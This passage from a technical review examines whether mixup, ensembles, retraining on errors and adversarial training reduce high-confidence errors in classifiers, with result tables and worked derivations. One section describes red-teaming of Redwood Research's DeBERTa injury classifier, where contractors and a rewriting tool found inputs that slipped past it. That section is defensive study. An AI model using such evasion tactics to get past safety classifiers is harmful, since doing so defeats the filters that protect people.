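| No mixup | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |

The network with $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10 must have been underconfident. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the overconfident part of the ECE can't exceed the error rate, which is 4% here. At least six of the ECE's ten percentage points therefore come from underconfidence.

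Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether the images or the labels were responsible by blending the images as before but giving each blend only the label of its dominant image. The calibration benefit disappeared. They also defined an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and weights each excess by the bin's confidence. This error fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, but it is also zero for a network that is underconfident everywhere. They didn't report confidence on wrong predictions separately.

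Theory followed two years later. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that mixup can improve calibration when a model has many parameters relative to its training examples, and harms it when there are very few. In their simplest model, the two classes are round clouds of points with spread $\sigma$, centered at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. A linear classifier estimates the center from $n$ examples in $p$ dimensions. Noise makes this estimate too long, so the logits are too large. For large $n$ and $p$, the factor that would correct them is about

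$$\frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 p/n}$$

In this model, mixup multiplies the logits by about $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$, regardless of the data. At $\alpha = 1$ this is 2/3, which is exactly the correct factor if $\lVert\theta^*\rVert = \sigma$ and there are two examples per dimension. With 1,000 examples per dimension, the correct factor is 0.999, so mixup would make a well-calibrated classifier underconfident.

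Multiplying all the logits by 2/3 is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 1.5$. The simple model therefore explains why mixup can help, but gives no reason to prefer mixup to temperature scaling, which fits the factor to held-out data instead of fixing it in advance.

### After temperature scaling

Wang and colleagues compared mixup with ordinary training before and after temperature scaling. They trained four sizes of ResNet on four image collections with three values of $\alpha$, averaging three runs each. Mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons before scaling, but the higher ECE in 39 of them afterwards. For the largest network, ResNet-152, the ECE before and after scaling was:

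| Images | No mixup | Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.6% → 0.9% | 1.4% → 1.1% | 12.9% → 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.5% → 0.7% | 2.5% → 1.1% | 11.2% → 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.7% → 2.4% | 5.6% → 1.7% | 7.6% → 3.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.6% → 1.3% | 10.4% → 2.1% | 5.9% → 2.0% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, mixup with $\alpha = 1$ is much better calibrated than ordinary training before temperature scaling, but it loses this advantage when both networks are scaled. CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 0.1$ is an exception, since mixup remained better calibrated after scaling for all four networks.

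To find the cause, Wang and colleagues tested partial versions of mixup. Versions that softened labels had much higher ECE after scaling than those that kept plain labels, whether or not they also mixed the images. A likely reason is that softened labels push all training examples toward similar confidence. Scaling with a single temperature raises or lowers all confidences together, so it can't restore lost differences in confidence between easy and hard images. Keeping plain labels avoided this problem but lost mixup's gain in accuracy.

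Their remedy blends each pair of images twice, in different proportions, and solves two linear equations to estimate a separate output for each image. Training then compares those outputs with the images' original, unmixed labels. In their experiments, this gave better accuracy and calibration than mixup.

Most of the differences after scaling are below one percentage point, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any one of them. A higher ECE after scaling doesn't by itself mean that confidence is worse at ranking right predictions above wrong ones.

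Temperature scaling is also less effective when labels are noisy. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) compared ordinary training with mixup on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with label noise. Temperature scaling could improve the ordinary networks, but not to the level of the mixup networks, which it barely changed. One explanation is that an ordinary network can memorize conflicting labels and become certain where classes overlap. A single temperature cannot lower its confidence there without also lowering it on clear images. Mixup is therefore easier to justify for ambiguous data than for clean benchmarks.

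### Mixup in ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, which also tends to lower confidence. Suppose four networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35, with "dog" as the only other class. Their average confidence is 0.875, because the last network is 65% confident in "dog", but the ensemble's confidence is 0.80. Ensembles are also usually more accurate than their members. Lower confidence and higher accuracy improve calibration if the members are overconfident, but worsen it if mixup has already made them underconfident.

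*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) reports the harm in its title for three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In its CIFAR-100 plots of accuracy minus confidence at each confidence level, only the networks trained with mixup were underconfident, and the mixup ensemble was more underconfident than a single mixup network. The plots combine right and wrong predictions, so they don't show confidence on errors alone. On ImageNet the harm was negligible, with ECE rising from 2.0% to 2.1%.

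Their correction, CAMixup, checks each class on validation images after every pass through the training data, and applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10 it used mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes, but for cars and ships in fewer than 10%. They also combined mixup and CAMixup with AugMix, in ensembles of four networks that share most of their weights:

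| Training of the ensemble | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 ECE, corrupted | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| AugMix and mixup | 1.7% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| AugMix and CAMixup | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

AugMix alone didn't make the ensembles underconfident, which supports the view that soft labels are the cause. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) used a different augmentation for each member of an ensemble and improved calibration and accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. It also trained on some unaltered images to avoid poor calibration on ordinary images.

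### Measurements since 2025

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tried to keep the robustness of strong mixup without its poor calibration. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a network for the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training data. Searching for that distribution takes a lot of computation, so they approximate DRO by adding a penalty to the loss that is larger when small changes to the image change the loss more.

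They tested two kinds of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on versions of both with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a PreActResNet-18. NoisyMix is a stronger relative of mixup that mixes the network's internal features and adds noise:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
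| No mixing | 94.7% | 3.3% | 75.5% | 17.6% |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | 95.7% | 2.5% | 77.0% | 10.1% |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.2, with DRO | 95.8% | 1.1% | 78.0% | 11.0% |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 95.7% | 14.7% | 79.2% | 12.6% |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1, with DRO | 96.0% | 6.0% | 79.7% | 7.5% |
| NoisyMix, $\alpha$ = 1 | 95.3% | 20.4% | 91.5% | 21.2% |
| NoisyMix, $\alpha$ = 1, with DRO | 95.6% | 11.1% | 91.6% | 10.7% |

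DRO roughly halved the ECE of the networks trained with strong mixup and hardly changed their accuracy. But weak mixup without DRO gave a lower ECE on clean images than strong mixup with DRO, though its accuracy on corrupted images was two or three points lower. Hu and colleagues used a single random seed. They also didn't apply temperature scaling, which might provide part of DRO's benefit with less computation.

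The mixup results give ECE but not separate confidences for right and wrong predictions. The bound from the previous section, $\text{ECE} \le e\,m_w + a(1-m_r)$, still limits how high $m_r$, the mean confidence on right predictions, could have been. With $\alpha = 1$, ECE was 14.7% at 95.7% accuracy, so $m_r$ must have been below 0.90, even if every wrong prediction had a confidence of 1. If the network trained without mixup was overconfident at every confidence level, as is common for this kind of network, its $m_r$ was about 0.98 or higher. Strong mixup would then have lowered mean confidence on right predictions by at least eight percentage points.

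We can learn almost nothing about wrong predictions from the bound because they make up only 4.3% of the total. A method could remove most confident errors, or none of them, and have nearly the same ECE.

Nauen and colleagues tested whether better labels alone could improve CutMix. Their method, OA-CutMix, pastes patches exactly as CutMix does but sets the label according to how much of each object is still visible, using outlines that a segmentation model draws before training. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-50 and of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and the OA-CutMix figures are for the version that counts visible object pixels:

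| Training | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet-200 | ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | DeiT-S, CIFAR-100 | DeiT-S, ImageNet-200 | DeiT-S, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 8.2% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 19.1% | 11.2% | 30.4% |
| Mixup | 6.0% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| CutMix | 11.1% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| OA-CutMix | 3.4% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 6.9% |

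Mixing images improved calibration most where the network trained without mixing was badly calibrated, as on Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, where the unmixed ResNet-50 had an ECE of only 4.4%, mixup raised it to 17.6%. The mixup network was 87.7% accurate, so overconfidence could account for at most 12.3 points of its ECE, and at least five points came from underconfidence. CutMix and OA-CutMix train on the same kind of blended images, so the difference between their results comes from the labels. Averaged over all the networks and datasets, correcting the labels more than halved CutMix's ECE for both ResNet and DeiT. Nauen and colleagues don't report confidence on errors. They also don't report ECE after temperature scaling, so it isn't clear how much of OA-CutMix's advantage would remain.

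Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond One-Hot Labels* that images made by overlaying two photographs look too little like real ambiguous photographs for a network to learn useful uncertainty from them. They instead use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to create pictures of a single animal partway between two classes. The pictures often don't match the requested proportions of each class, so they re-estimate the labels using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They report better calibration than earlier methods.

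Another of these studies concerns skin cancer. May, Caton and Dondio (2026), in *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, trained two EfficientNets on 80% of a collection of 33,126 labelled images, applying each augmentation to a random part of the training data. RandAugment and TrivialAugment apply randomly chosen ordinary alterations and leave the label unchanged. The AUC in the table measures how well the network ranks melanomas above benign lesions, not how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones:

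| Augmentation | EfficientNet-B0 ECE | EfficientNet-B0 AUC | EfficientNet-B2 ECE | EfficientNet-B2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.881 | 2.1% | 0.884 |
| CutMix | 2.6% | 0.894 | 1.8% | 0.882 |
| Mixup | 2.5% | 0.879 | 2.0% | 0.870 |
| RandAugment | 2.1% | 0.866 | 1.8% | 0.876 |
| TrivialAugment | 1.8% | 0.880 | 1.7% | 0.884 |

All four methods lowered the ECE of both networks, and TrivialAugment lowered it the most, so better calibration doesn't require soft labels. For EfficientNet-B2, though, ECE fell by at most 0.4 percentage points on a test set of about 3,300 images, which is too small a difference to rely on.

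A larger problem is that benign images outnumber melanomas by about 55 to 1, which leaves roughly 60 melanomas in the test set. A classifier that labelled every lesion benign with 98.2% confidence would have an ECE near zero and miss every melanoma. May and colleagues conclude that better calibration leads to safer diagnosis, but they don't report confidence on errors, so we can't tell from their results whether augmentation reduced the number of melanomas confidently labelled benign.

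### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Augmentation improves calibration more clearly on corrupted images than on clean ones. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so an ordinary network becomes more overconfident, and mixup offsets this by lowering confidence. Hu and colleagues found that on clean CIFAR-10 images, mixup with $\alpha = 1$ had over four times the ECE of the network trained without mixup, but on corrupted images it had the lower ECE of the two. Wen and colleagues also found that mixup ensembles kept a low ECE under corruption.

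The offset works only if confidence falls about as much as accuracy does. NoisyMix still classified 91.5% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, so there was little overconfidence to offset. Its ECE of 21.2% on those images includes at least 12 percentage points of underconfidence.

The main evidence here on images from classes the network has never seen is still from 2019. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks with and without mixup on STL-10, a ten-class image collection, then tested them on ImageNet photographs from other classes and on images of pure noise. Every confident prediction on such inputs is a high-confidence error. The mixup network was noticeably less confident than the ordinary one on both kinds of input. Its confidence also distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones better, with an AUROC of 0.83 rather than 0.81 for the photographs and 0.96 rather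 than 0.73 for the noise.

They report that temperature scaling reduced these AUROCs to 0.56 and 0.54, and explain that it lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and temperature scaling changes that order only for some pairs of images. Such a large drop is surprising and needs replication. Mixup's gain on photographs was only three points, on one network. Noise is also much easier to recognize than an unfamiliar animal.

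## Does retraining on misclassified inputs remove high-confidence errors?

Retraining on errors works best when the network was wrong because it was trained on too few examples of some kind of input. If it classifies foxes as dogs, a few hundred correctly labelled images of foxes will usually help. Retraining on ambiguous or mislabelled inputs distorts the network's confidence and can create high-confidence errors. Several experiments between 2016 and 2024 tested forms of retraining, but most measured accuracy or the success of an attack, so they offer only indirect evidence about confidence.

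### Giving mistakes more weight

The simplest method multiplies the loss on each misclassified training example by a weight $w$ greater than 1. If $w$ is a whole number, adding $w-1$ extra copies of the example has the same effect on the total loss.

Boosting focused training on misclassified examples long before modern neural networks. AdaBoost, its best-known form, trains a series of simple classifiers. After each one, it raises the weights of the examples that the classifier got wrong until they make up half the total weight, then trains the next classifier on the reweighted data. If the first classifier gets 20% of the examples wrong, each of those gets four times the weight of each correctly classified example. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the classifiers.

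Hard-example mining trains mainly on the examples with the largest losses. It is common in object detection, where easy patches of background far outnumber the objects. A newer method, Just Train Twice, trains one network briefly, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network from scratch with more weight on those examples. It is meant to help with groups that are rare in the training data, such as water birds photographed on land.

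### What extra weight does to a probability

Suppose photographs of a certain blurred kind show a cat 80% of the time and a dog 20% of the time, and nothing in the image tells them apart. The first network calls them all cats, so its errors are the dogs, and the dogs get weight $w$. Let $q$ be the true chance of a cat and $p$ the new network's probability for "cat". The expected loss is

$$-q\ln p \;-\; w(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

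Setting its derivative to zero gives the best prediction, which is simpler to read as log-odds:

$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)} \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln w$$

With $w=1$, the best prediction is the true chance, 0.8. With $w=4$, it falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. Even if the first network were perfectly calibrated on these photographs, the retrained one would be badly underconfident about cats.

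A larger weight reverses the prediction. At $w=36$, the best value of $p$ is 0.1, so the new network labels all of these photographs as dogs with confidence 0.9 and is wrong 80% of the time. In this case, retraining creates high-confidence errors on inputs where the original network's predictions could not have been improved.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem. If 2% of the photographs that clearly show cats are mislabeled "dog", a good network still classifies them all as cats, and its only apparent errors are the mislabeled photographs. If those get twenty times the weight, the best prediction for the probability of "cat" drops from 0.98 to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.40) = 0.71. This is a realistic danger, since more than a quarter of the images that a ResNet-50 got wrong in Guo's 2026 ImageNet comparison had wrong labels.

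Extra weight on misclassified inputs doesn't distort the best prediction when the errors come from ignorance rather than ambiguity. Suppose the first network called every arctic fox a dog, and all the foxes have correct labels. The weight multiplies the entire loss on arctic foxes, so the best prediction is "fox" with certainty at any weight. Extra weight can still help the network learn the foxes sooner, or prioritize fitting them when it is too small to fit everything. But an engineer looking only at a list of errors can't tell which come from ignorance and which from ambiguity.

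Temperature scaling can't correct this distortion. At $w=4$, true chances of 0.98 and 0.80 become predictions of 0.92 and 0.50. No temperature turns 0.50 back into 0.80, because the two logits are equal and stay equal when divided by the same number. The exact correction is to add $\ln w$ to the logit of whichever class the first network predicted, which requires keeping that network. AdaBoost effectively does this in the cat example. It gives the first classifier a weight of $\tfrac12\ln 4$, and the usual conversion from votes to probabilities, $1/(1+e^{-2F})$ for a total vote $F$, gives 0.8.

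Adding errors collected during use to the training set has the same effect as giving them more weight. Suppose the training set holds 100 of the blurred photographs, 80 cats and 20 dogs, and the network is then used on 1,000 more. If an engineer adds only the 200 errors, all of them dogs, the training set has 80 cats and 220 dogs. The best probability for "cat" is now 0.27, so the retrained network answers "dog" and is wrong on four-fifths of these photographs. Adding all 1,000 would have given 880 cats and 220 dogs, and kept the probability at 0.8. It is therefore safer to use the errors to identify which kinds of input the network gets wrong, then label a random sample of each kind, including inputs it got right. Engineers can also make the network less confident on ambiguous inputs by training it directly with a low-confidence target.

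### Too few mistakes, and the wrong ones

A network that fits its training data has almost no training errors to learn from. At 99.9% accuracy on 50,000 training images, only 50 errors remain, and many of them probably have wrong labels. Adversarial training makes the training images harder to classify, but the network may still make few errors on them. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that a network can reach almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images while doing much worse on attacked test images.

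Just Train Twice avoids this problem by stopping the first network early, while it still makes mistakes. Engineers can instead split the data into five parts, train on four, collect the errors on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. This finds errors on inputs that the network hasn't memorized, but it requires training five networks. Engineers can also generate new failures or pay people to find them.

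Retraining on the collected errors may still do little to prevent new ones. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally common kinds of error and, optimistically, that retraining on one example of a kind fixes that kind completely. Retraining on 100 collected errors would then fix about 10% of the kinds, and retraining on 1,000 would fix 63%. In both cases, the network would score perfectly on the collected errors. If some kinds are more common than others, the first errors collected will prevent a larger share of future errors than this, but the rare kinds will take longer to find.

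### Retraining on confident mistakes

One older experiment did measure confidence separately for right and wrong predictions. In *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, Fan and Yezzi (2018) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, then retrained it on subsets of its training images. Each subset in the table below combines images that the network had originally classified correctly with high confidence and an equal number that it had misclassified. The misclassified images were either its least confident errors or its most confident ones.

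The results are averages over 50 runs on test images that were not used to choose the subsets. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Share of images used | Errors included | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence on errors | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Least confident | 53.6% | 79.7% | 58.0% | +16.0 |
| 25% | Most confident | 51.5% | 66.6% | 44.8% | +4.5 |
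| 50% | Least confident | 65.8% | 88.1% | 70.2% | +16.2 |
| 50% | Most confident | 60.5% | 75.6% | 50.5% | +5.2 |
| 75% | Least confident | 70.8% | 92.7% | 76.1% | +17.0 |
| 75% | Most confident | 70.9% | 80.5% | 55.8% | +2.4 |

Including the most confident errors in the largest subsets lowered confidence on new errors by 20 percentage points and removed most of the overconfidence, while accuracy stayed the same. Including them in the smaller subsets reduced accuracy, and Fan and Yezzi conclude that such images mislead a network that has little other data.

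Retraining lowered confidence in wrong predictions, but it also lowered confidence in correct ones, by 12 points in the largest subsets. We would expect this from the weighting formula. A training image whose label contradicts a confident prediction acts like a small amount of label noise, which makes the network less confident on similar inputs. Temperature scaling might have removed the same overconfidence without retraining. The gap between confidence on correct and wrong predictions widened from 17 to 25 points, but raising the temperature can also widen that gap when most confidences are near 1. Without an AUROC or a count of errors above a confidence threshold, it is unclear whether retraining made confidence better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones.

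The experiment also compared different errors with each other, not a network before and after adding errors to its training set. It therefore shows that the choice of errors can have a large effect on confidence, but not that adding errors is better than leaving them out.

### Misclassified examples in adversarial training

Adversarial training normally attacks every training image, including those that the network gets wrong without any attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether those images deserve special treatment. (This is a different Wang from the mixup study.)

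They first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step PGD attack. It classified 87% of the unaltered training images correctly. They took the 13% that it got wrong and an equal number that it got right, then retrained the network several times, changing the treatment of one group at a time:

| Change during retraining | Effect when applied to the misclassified images | Effect when applied to the correctly classified images |
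|---|---|---|
| No attack on the group | Robustness fell drastically | Robustness fell slightly |
| Weaker, one-step attack on the group | Almost no effect | Robustness tended to fall |
| Extra penalty if the attack changes the output | Robustness rose significantly | Robustness rose less |

So the misclassified images mattered more to robustness, but the strength of the attack on them mattered little. What the network had to learn from them made the difference. Wang and colleagues built this into a method called Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART), whose loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ and attacked copy $x'$ is

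$$\text{BCE}(p(x'),y)+\lambda\,\bigl(1-p_y(x)\bigr)\,\text{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\bigr)$$

$$\text{BCE}(p(x'),y)=-\ln p_y(x')-\ln\Bigl(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Bigr)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the network's output on the attacked image differs from its output on the original. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ gives this penalty more weight when the network assigns the correct class a low probability on the original image. The factor is 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 0.99 when it is 0.01. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty and was 5 in the main comparisons.

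BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss that grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. That sounds like a direct remedy for confident errors, but with three or more classes it also distorts confidence on ambiguous inputs. Leave out the attack and take an image whose true class chances are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the network reports exactly those numbers. If the network reports $a$ for the likeliest class and splits the rest equally, the expected boosted loss is, up to a constant,

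$$-0.6\ln a-0.6\ln(1+a)-0.8\ln(1-a)$$

This loss is lowest at $a=0.5$, so a network that minimized it would be underconfident by 0.1 on such images, even before any attack lowered its confidence further.

The KL penalty has a different weakness: it doesn't use the label. If the network confidently classifies a fox as a dog, the penalty is lowest when it also classifies the attacked image as a dog. *A3T* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2022) objects that MART therefore reinforces wrong predictions as well as right ones. But the boosted loss pushes predictions toward the correct label, so the net effect on confident errors isn't obvious.

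Their main objection applies to all adversarial training. When the network already misclassifies an image, an attack that raises the loss pushes the image deeper into the wrong class. Suppose that in a two-class problem the correct class's logit is 1 below the other, so the network is wrong with confidence 0.73. An attack that can widen this gap by 1 raises that confidence to 0.88. Training then has to fit a harder example than the original, and a large network may do so by bending its decision boundary around that one image.

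A3T reverses the attack for misclassified images. It searches for the change that most reduces confidence in the predicted class, which in the example brings the network to 0.5, and then trains on the result with the correct label. Altinisik and colleagues report these accuracies for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
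| MART | 83.6% | 55.7% |
| A3T | 89.0% | 52.1% |

MART was the most robust of the three methods, but it made about 27% more errors on unaltered images than standard adversarial training did. It would therefore also make more high-confidence errors on those images, unless the share of its errors made with high confidence was more than a fifth lower. A3T made the fewest errors on unaltered images but was somewhat less robust than MART. Neither paper reports how confident the models were when they made errors, so we can't tell which method makes the fewest high-confidence errors.

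Later work also found that misclassified images are important but difficult to handle. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied a kind of adversarial training that uses less computation, with a one-step attack. When they attacked only the misclassified images and trained on the others unaltered, training became unstable and robustness fell. When they attacked only the correctly classified images, training was more stable, but the network was less robust than one trained with attacks on all images.

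Leaving misclassified images out of training can even improve robustness. Fan and Yezzi removed the images that their network consistently misclassified and retrained a standard CIFAR-10 demonstration network without them. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy on ordinary images was 88.9% instead of 90.3%, but accuracy under a very small attack was 48.5% instead of 39.0%. This result doesn't contradict MART's, because Fan and Yezzi used ordinary rather than adversarial training, but the two results make it hard to defend any general rule that a network should train more on its mistakes.

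### Generated failures

In an early study of retraining on generated failures, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues trained networks to detect malware using 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. Their attack disguised a malicious app by adding up to 20 entries to its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. These additions don't affect what the app does.

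They then generated 20, 100 or 250 disguised malicious apps, mixed them with harmless ones, and trained each network on the mix for one more pass. They ran new attacks on the retrained networks, which is a better test than replaying the old ones. For a network trained on batches with 30% malware, the attack had originally succeeded against 73% of the malware that the network could detect. Retraining with 100 disguised apps lowered this rate to 67%, but retraining with 250 raised it to as much as 79%. For a network trained on batches with 50% malware, retraining with 250 disguised apps only lowered the rate from 69% to 68%.

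Grosse and colleagues conclude that retraining helps if the number of samples is right, but their evidence is weak. In their main experiment, a network with the same design and the same 30% malware share as the one they retrained had an attack success rate of 63%, ten points below the other network's rate before retraining. If two such networks can differ by ten points, changes of six points in either direction after retraining may be due to chance.

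The study also provides little evidence about confident errors. The attack stops as soon as the network's answer changes, so most disguised apps probably ended up just past the decision boundary, where the network is wrong with a confidence not far above 0.5. Retraining on them mainly exposes the network to low-confidence errors.

Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, searched for confident errors on purpose. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. Each action rotated an ImageNet photograph, darkened it and changed its color saturation by chosen amounts, with 125 combinations in all. If the classifier still got the photograph right, the program received −1. If the classifier got it wrong with confidence $c$, the reward was

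$$K\ln\frac{c}{1-c+\text{const}}$$

where $K$ is a scaling factor and the small constant prevents division by zero. An error at confidence 0.5 earns about zero, one at 0.9 about $2.2K$, and one at 0.99 about $4.6K$. The search therefore favors combinations that make the classifier confidently wrong.

It found far more failures than simpler methods such as random search. For AlexNet, an old and fairly inaccurate network, it found 499, while the other methods each found at most 44. It found 153 for ResNet-50 and 109 for the more accurate EfficientNetV2, while the other methods each found at most 22 for either network.

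A person then picked the combination of changes they most wanted to fix, and Sagar and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network on it. When they ran the search again, it found fewer failures. The chosen combination caused fewer errors, but the remaining failures were concentrated on other combinations. Sagar and colleagues suggest repeating the process with the new worst case, and hope that each round moves the failures to conditions that are less likely in practice.

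It is harder to tell whether the remaining errors were less confident. For AlexNet, total reward rose after retraining, although the search found fewer failures. The reward grows with the confidence of each error, so the remaining errors may have been more confident. Sagar and colleagues instead attribute the increase to AlexNet's low accuracy, which leaves it with failures everywhere. They don't report the confidence of the errors.

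They also ran the search on a network adversarially trained with one-step attacks. It had become more resistant to small changes, but it still failed on larger rotations and darker images. A network can do well against the kind of failure it trained on and still misclassify altered images that a person would easily recognize.

### Errors found by people

Some failures are hard to generate automatically because no program can check whether an answer is correct. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), used people to generate them instead. Their classifier took a short story excerpt and a proposed next sentence, and estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury to a character. The goal was to catch every such sentence.

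The first classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa, learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts. Contractors then tried to fool it. The system accepted an attack only if the classifier gave a probability of injury below 0.05 and the contractor believed there was an injury. Every attack that the contractor had judged correctly was therefore an error at confidence above 0.95, so retraining on these attacks tests the effect of retraining on high-confidence errors specifically.

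In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote 1,492 training examples unaided. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks to produce 12,514 more. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. Other people labelled the examples and judged that some were not injurious. Ziegler and colleagues removed an ordinary excerpt for each new example they added, so the retrained classifiers didn't benefit from more data.

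Retraining made the classifier harder to fool. With the tool, the average time contractors needed to find a new error rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. The final classifier also resisted most attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining errors were mostly old ones that retraining had missed rather than new ones it had caused.

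On ordinary inputs, retraining made no visible difference. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new excerpts without selecting for classifier errors, and 2,447 of them contained injuries. The classifiers blocked any sentence with a predicted injury probability above about 0.002, so any injury they missed was an error made with about 99.8% confidence or more. The original classifier missed two injuries, and the three retrained classifiers missed three, two and two. All four blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

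This is close to the comparison needed, since it counts very confident errors on fresh inputs before and after retraining, but two errors are too few to show an improvement. Even if retraining had removed both, a drop from two to zero would happen by chance about one time in four. The result rules out a large increase in these errors, but not a large relative decrease.

Redwood Research, the AI safety organization that ran the project, was more pessimistic in a later review, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, than in the paper. After publication, a researcher spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

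The review also found that the classifier had barely learned the contractors' examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it still classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless, although about two-thirds of them contained injuries. Retraining had evidently raised many scores enough to cross a threshold of 0.002, but almost never enough to make injury the more probable answer. Much of that improvement might not show up in a system with a confidence threshold of 0.9. Redwood Research thinks the model was too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples.

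The examples were also a problem. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone's throat had been slit the day before. These cases taught the classifier little about exploding eyes. Careful readers may disagree on how to label them, and the weighting formula predicts that training on such ambiguous inputs will distort the classifier's confidence rather than improve its ability to recognize injuries.

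Redwood Research also suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing the style of the attacks. Contractors reused tricks that worked, and the classifier could learn to flag text with those tricks without getting better at detecting injuries in other text. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. It now recommends many small rounds, with retraining after each, so that a trick soon stops working and contractors have to look for other kinds of errors. It would also reward them for the most blatant injuries that the classifier misses, not for the lowest scores.

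## Can a classifier be trained to doubt the predictions it gets wrong?

A network can be trained to be less confident, but rarely on its own errors, because a well-trained network makes few errors on its training data. Most methods therefore use substitutes, such as altered images or images mixed with unrelated pictures. Some of these methods improve how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones on small image datasets, though part of the gain often comes from higher accuracy.

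Labels that express doubt have one clear advantage over correct labels. In the last section's example, 80% of a set of blurred photographs show cats, and adding 35 extra copies of each misclassified dog, labelled "dog", makes "dog" the best prediction, with confidence 0.9. If the extra copies are instead labelled "half cat, half dog", the best prediction is still "cat", with confidence 0.54. The network is then underconfident, but it makes no high-confidence errors.

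### Doubt that grows with distance

Ordinary adversarial training trains a classifier to predict the correct label for every attacked image. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT; Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) trains it to be less certain the more the attack has changed the image. CCAT applies the attack to half of each training batch and leaves the other half unaltered, with its usual labels.

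The attack looks for the change $\delta$ that gives some wrong class the highest possible probability:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\; p_k(x+\delta)$$

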